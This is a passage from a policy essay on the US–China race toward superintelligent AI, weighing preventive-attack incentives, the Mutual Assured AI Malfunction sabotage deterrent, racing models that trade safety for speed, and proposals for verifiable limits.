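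As one form of that caution, Amodei suggested in his November essay that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If China didn't slow down as well, the delay would use up a third of a six-month lead. Parrack thinks the United States can give up that time, since its advantage in chips would remain.

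Politicians tend to be less specific. Lawfare quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that America would "fall behind everywhere" if it fell behind on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz's argument that beating China means avoiding European-style regulation. Lobbyists made the same case for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. These arguments would work just as well if finishing first brought an ordinary industrial advantage rather than everything.

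The critics mostly accept that an ordinary advantage is worth having. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he asks what it is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, because one country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by making possible a cyberattack that the victim can neither stop nor recover from. Harris and Amodei both need to answer his questions about the lead.

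Ding rejects the idea that the window is short. If AI takes a decade or more to change national power, he argues, export controls look worse, because China will have time to build its own chip industry. He also doubts that China would put equally good models to better use, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. His argument is weakest on self-improvement. A reader objected that, apart from one sentence, his reply is dismissive of the possibility. This is slightly unfair, because he also discusses an OpenAI project in which AI wrote all the code and the staff spent their Fridays cleaning it up. But we can't infer from a project with three engineers, or from the history of electricity, how fast AI research will go once machines do most of it.

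Wang is sceptical only of the decisive advantage and prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes power stations, factories and getting companies to use the technology. Roggeveen, writing for the Lowy Institute, is more open to the idea that AI is a race. He notes that getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but coming second or third mattered much less in the Cold War. He thinks whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a greater weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival or only competing for advantage.

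## Whether rumours of a breakthrough would cause a rush or an attack

An attack is preemptive if an enemy seems about to strike, and preventive if no strike is coming but the enemy is growing stronger and the attacker would rather fight now than later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, notes that preemptive war may be legal and preventive war usually isn't. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

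In Harris's scenario, the Russians and Chinese hear that a company is about to deploy a superintelligent machine. If they attacked, the strike would be preventive, because nobody is attacking them yet and they would be acting mostly to avoid being weak later. It would be preemptive only if they expected the owners to use the machine against them almost at once. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) do see it that way, arguing in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defence.

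### Why a promise of restraint wouldn't help

The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a rising power can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem.

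Suppose two rivals are arguing over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting it. Fighting is then worth 30 on average to each side, and splitting the prize is worth 50, so they split it. Now suppose one side will soon have a machine that raises its chance of winning to 95%. Once the machine is running, the other side would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win, so the stronger side can take everything without a war. The stronger side can promise today to go on sharing, and may mean it, but nobody will be able to enforce the promise. So the weaker side has to compare the 30 it would get from fighting now with what it would get from sharing until the machine arrives. That could be a lot if the change takes decades, but very little if it takes six months.

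In Fearon's theory, a declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Harris's claim describes about the worst commitment problem possible, because the shift in power would be both enormous and fast.

### What a rumour would have to be worth

We can turn "mere rumors" into a test. A rival gains by striking only if

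q × p × s × L > C

Here q is the chance that the rumour is true, p the chance that the lead would then be decisive, and s the chance that a strike would work. L is the loss that a successful strike would avoid, and C is the loss that the war would cause. The table sets L at 100. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Leader and report | q | p | s | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced leader, solid report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73 |
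| Convinced leader, faint rumour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Doubtful leader, certain report | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Doubtful leader, faint rumour | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the loss from war is set at 30, only the convinced leader with a solid report attacks. That leader would need to think the rumour at least 37% likely to be true. The doubtful leader wouldn't attack even with proof. A rumour is therefore dangerous mainly when it reaches people who already believe what Harris believed about the value of a lead.

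Passing the test doesn't make a strike the best choice, since the rival could also spy, copy, negotiate or wait for better information. And a cost of 30 is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. If retaliation would be as bad as the defeat it was meant to avoid, C is 100 and no rumour can justify a strike, however well founded. Sabotage is another matter. If an untraceable cyberattack costs only 2, the doubtful leader might launch one on a faint rumour. (Sabotage that merely delays the rival avoids less than the full loss, so even this is generous.)

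Thirty years after publishing his theory of war, Fearon wrote about AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with far better AI, because a disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide weapons elsewhere. He concludes that the fear of a rival developing such AI first doesn't warrant intensive racing or preemptive attack. He adds that if we assume no limits on what AI might do, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

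### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, he may be wrong about what frightened leaders would do. Mueller argues in his chapter that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts do. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in his own chapter that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

The most direct study of this is from RAND. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compared three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. It found that a preventive war was more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, whereas Harris imagined the laggards panicking. One plausible reason is that a country which already has AGI may have better weapons to strike with, and its target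 can't yet reply in kind.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept that finding. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the paper gives four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the strategies would work, the expense and losses they would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The first three correspond roughly to the terms of our test. The fourth matters because starting a war early adds no expense or losses if it would happen anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first.

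A RAND exercise gives some support to the idea that belief drives behaviour. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. But it is much easier to recommend such a response in an exercise than to order it in reality.

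China's leaders may not hold these beliefs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American AI closely and probably to see inside the projects, but adds that a larger share of influential people there seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it than they do. In that case it would want spies in the laboratories, and an attack would be counterproductive.

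### What happened with nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, whose history Richard Rhodes tells in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), is the clearest case of a rumour causing a rush. Refugee physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in 1939. Germany had given up on a large-scale bomb effort by 1942. The American project continued even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that there was no German bomb. The Allies also sabotaged the German programme, but they were already at war with Germany, so we can't infer from this whether a rumour would make a country at peace attack.

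From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and knew that the Soviet Union would try to catch up. Burdette and Demelash worry about a leader in this position, with a monopoly to protect. Russell Buhite and William Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), traced how seriously Americans discussed a preventive war. John von Neumann, the mathematician on Harris's scale of intelligence, still favoured one in 1950. The United States never launched one, but it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, so its restraint may have owed a good deal to the poor odds. Governments can also miss real breakthroughs, as well as believe in false ones. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for it.

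Washington had much better information about China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow in July 1963, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify a strike, and in September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later. In our terms, q was close to 1 and p was low. People who think AI will be decisive can fairly reply that their p is higher.

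Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the attackers evidently did not need proof of an imminent bomb. Estimates of how long the attacks set back Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years. Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American "preemption" of that programme, although "prevention" would be more accurate. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is a better guide to what might happen to data centres in a country without the bomb than to an attack on the United States or China.

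### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would interfere if a rival tried to turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. It would begin with espionage and covert sabotage and, if necessary, go on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. If each side expects this, they argue, neither will try to gain that dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

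The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages an AI project before anyone has used the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM therefore doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, as retaliation would. They want states to tell each other in advance what would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate, and to let inspectors verify what is happening in data centres. Their main red line is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no humans involved to build their own successors.

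It isn't clear that a foreign government could see anyone cross that line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make it much more capable after training. A company might also automate its research gradually, so that no single step justifies an attack. Amodei describes AI increasingly helping to build its successors, which fits this worry. The plan is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack unmistakably crosses a line.

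Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without exact thresholds. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. They also cite forecasts that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The point about ambiguity is fair, but a training run isn't obvious to everyone the way a blackout is, so a state could sabotage a harmless project because of a rumour, or miss a dangerous one.

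MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. If a model is damaged, developers can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but both kept going, more slowly. A state that wanted to stop its rival might have to threaten things outside AI, which is far more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if laboratories become very hard to hack, missiles will be the only way left to threaten them.

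Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if it didn't stop every project. They say that smaller acts of sabotage would signal alarm and force the rival to spend money on protection, and that a refusal to negotiate would reveal the rival's intentions. They add that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. That is partly right, since governments could already bomb data centres before MAIM was proposed. But MAIM works only if leaders are convinced that a rival's lead would be fatal, and RAND associates that belief with the highest odds of attack. Spreading it among leaders who don't yet hold it could therefore make an attack more likely.

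MIRI asks why, if the incentive is so strong, we don't already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Neither side has fully answered this. The most likely explanation is that few leaders believe in decisive superintelligence strongly enough to act on it, though covert sabotage could also have gone unnoticed.

### Speeding up and cutting corners

A frightened rival can also work faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for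 enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care k, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than k − Δ. This is worth doing if k − Δ is greater than k(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford to be only this careful:

k = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

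With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity, the leader's care is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Increasing the lead to 0.5 has the same effect, even with complete enmity. These percentages come from a very simple model in which care never makes a product better, but they show why a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. They also support Amodei's hope of using a lead to slow down.

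Armstrong and his co-authors found that information increases the danger in their model. Teams are most careful when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues almost the reverse in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states don't know how close their rivals are, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Both could be right, because Kreps is concerned with states misjudging each other and the model is about teams cutting corners. Publishing the true state of the race might make states less likely to attack but also lead developers to rush.

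The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy also reports that competition can make the race to AGI less safe (*New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*). Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, said this was already happening, with the leading companies concentrating on more capable systems while safety fell behind. Ordinary competition was enough to cause this, without any rumour of superintelligence.

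Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that racing defeats its own purpose. A country would race because it thinks that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and that other states know this, but those states would then have a reason to attack before it finishes. Haste also makes losing control more likely, and success would give a few people so much power that it could destroy the democracy they were supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only because it doubts that the other will hold back.

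Whether they are right depends on whether leaders prefer winning to mutual restraint. A leader who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control, and that rivals won't notice it in time, can still want to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the American–Chinese race for RAND and found that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. So the case for restraint gets stronger as both sides' fear of AI grows relative to their fear of each other.

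### Removing the motive

A rumour would be less frightening if a country could survive coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than stake everything on winning. In our test this lowers both p and s, and it doesn't require trusting anybody. But it costs money, and Mueller acknowledges elsewhere that it is hard to defend everything an enemy might attack.

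The other way is to agree on limits. By September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI wanted someone to slow the race down. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who made new commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

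A common limit would reduce the fear that a rival is about to leap ahead, provided everyone could check that it was being kept. Fearon's problem arises again here, because a laboratory that is about to pull ahead has the most to gain from breaking its promise, and a foreign government has little reason to accept a figure that the laboratory calculated for itself. The parties would also need a way to measure capability. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, but it misses much of what makes a model capable. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make its model more capable without making it better at predicting text.
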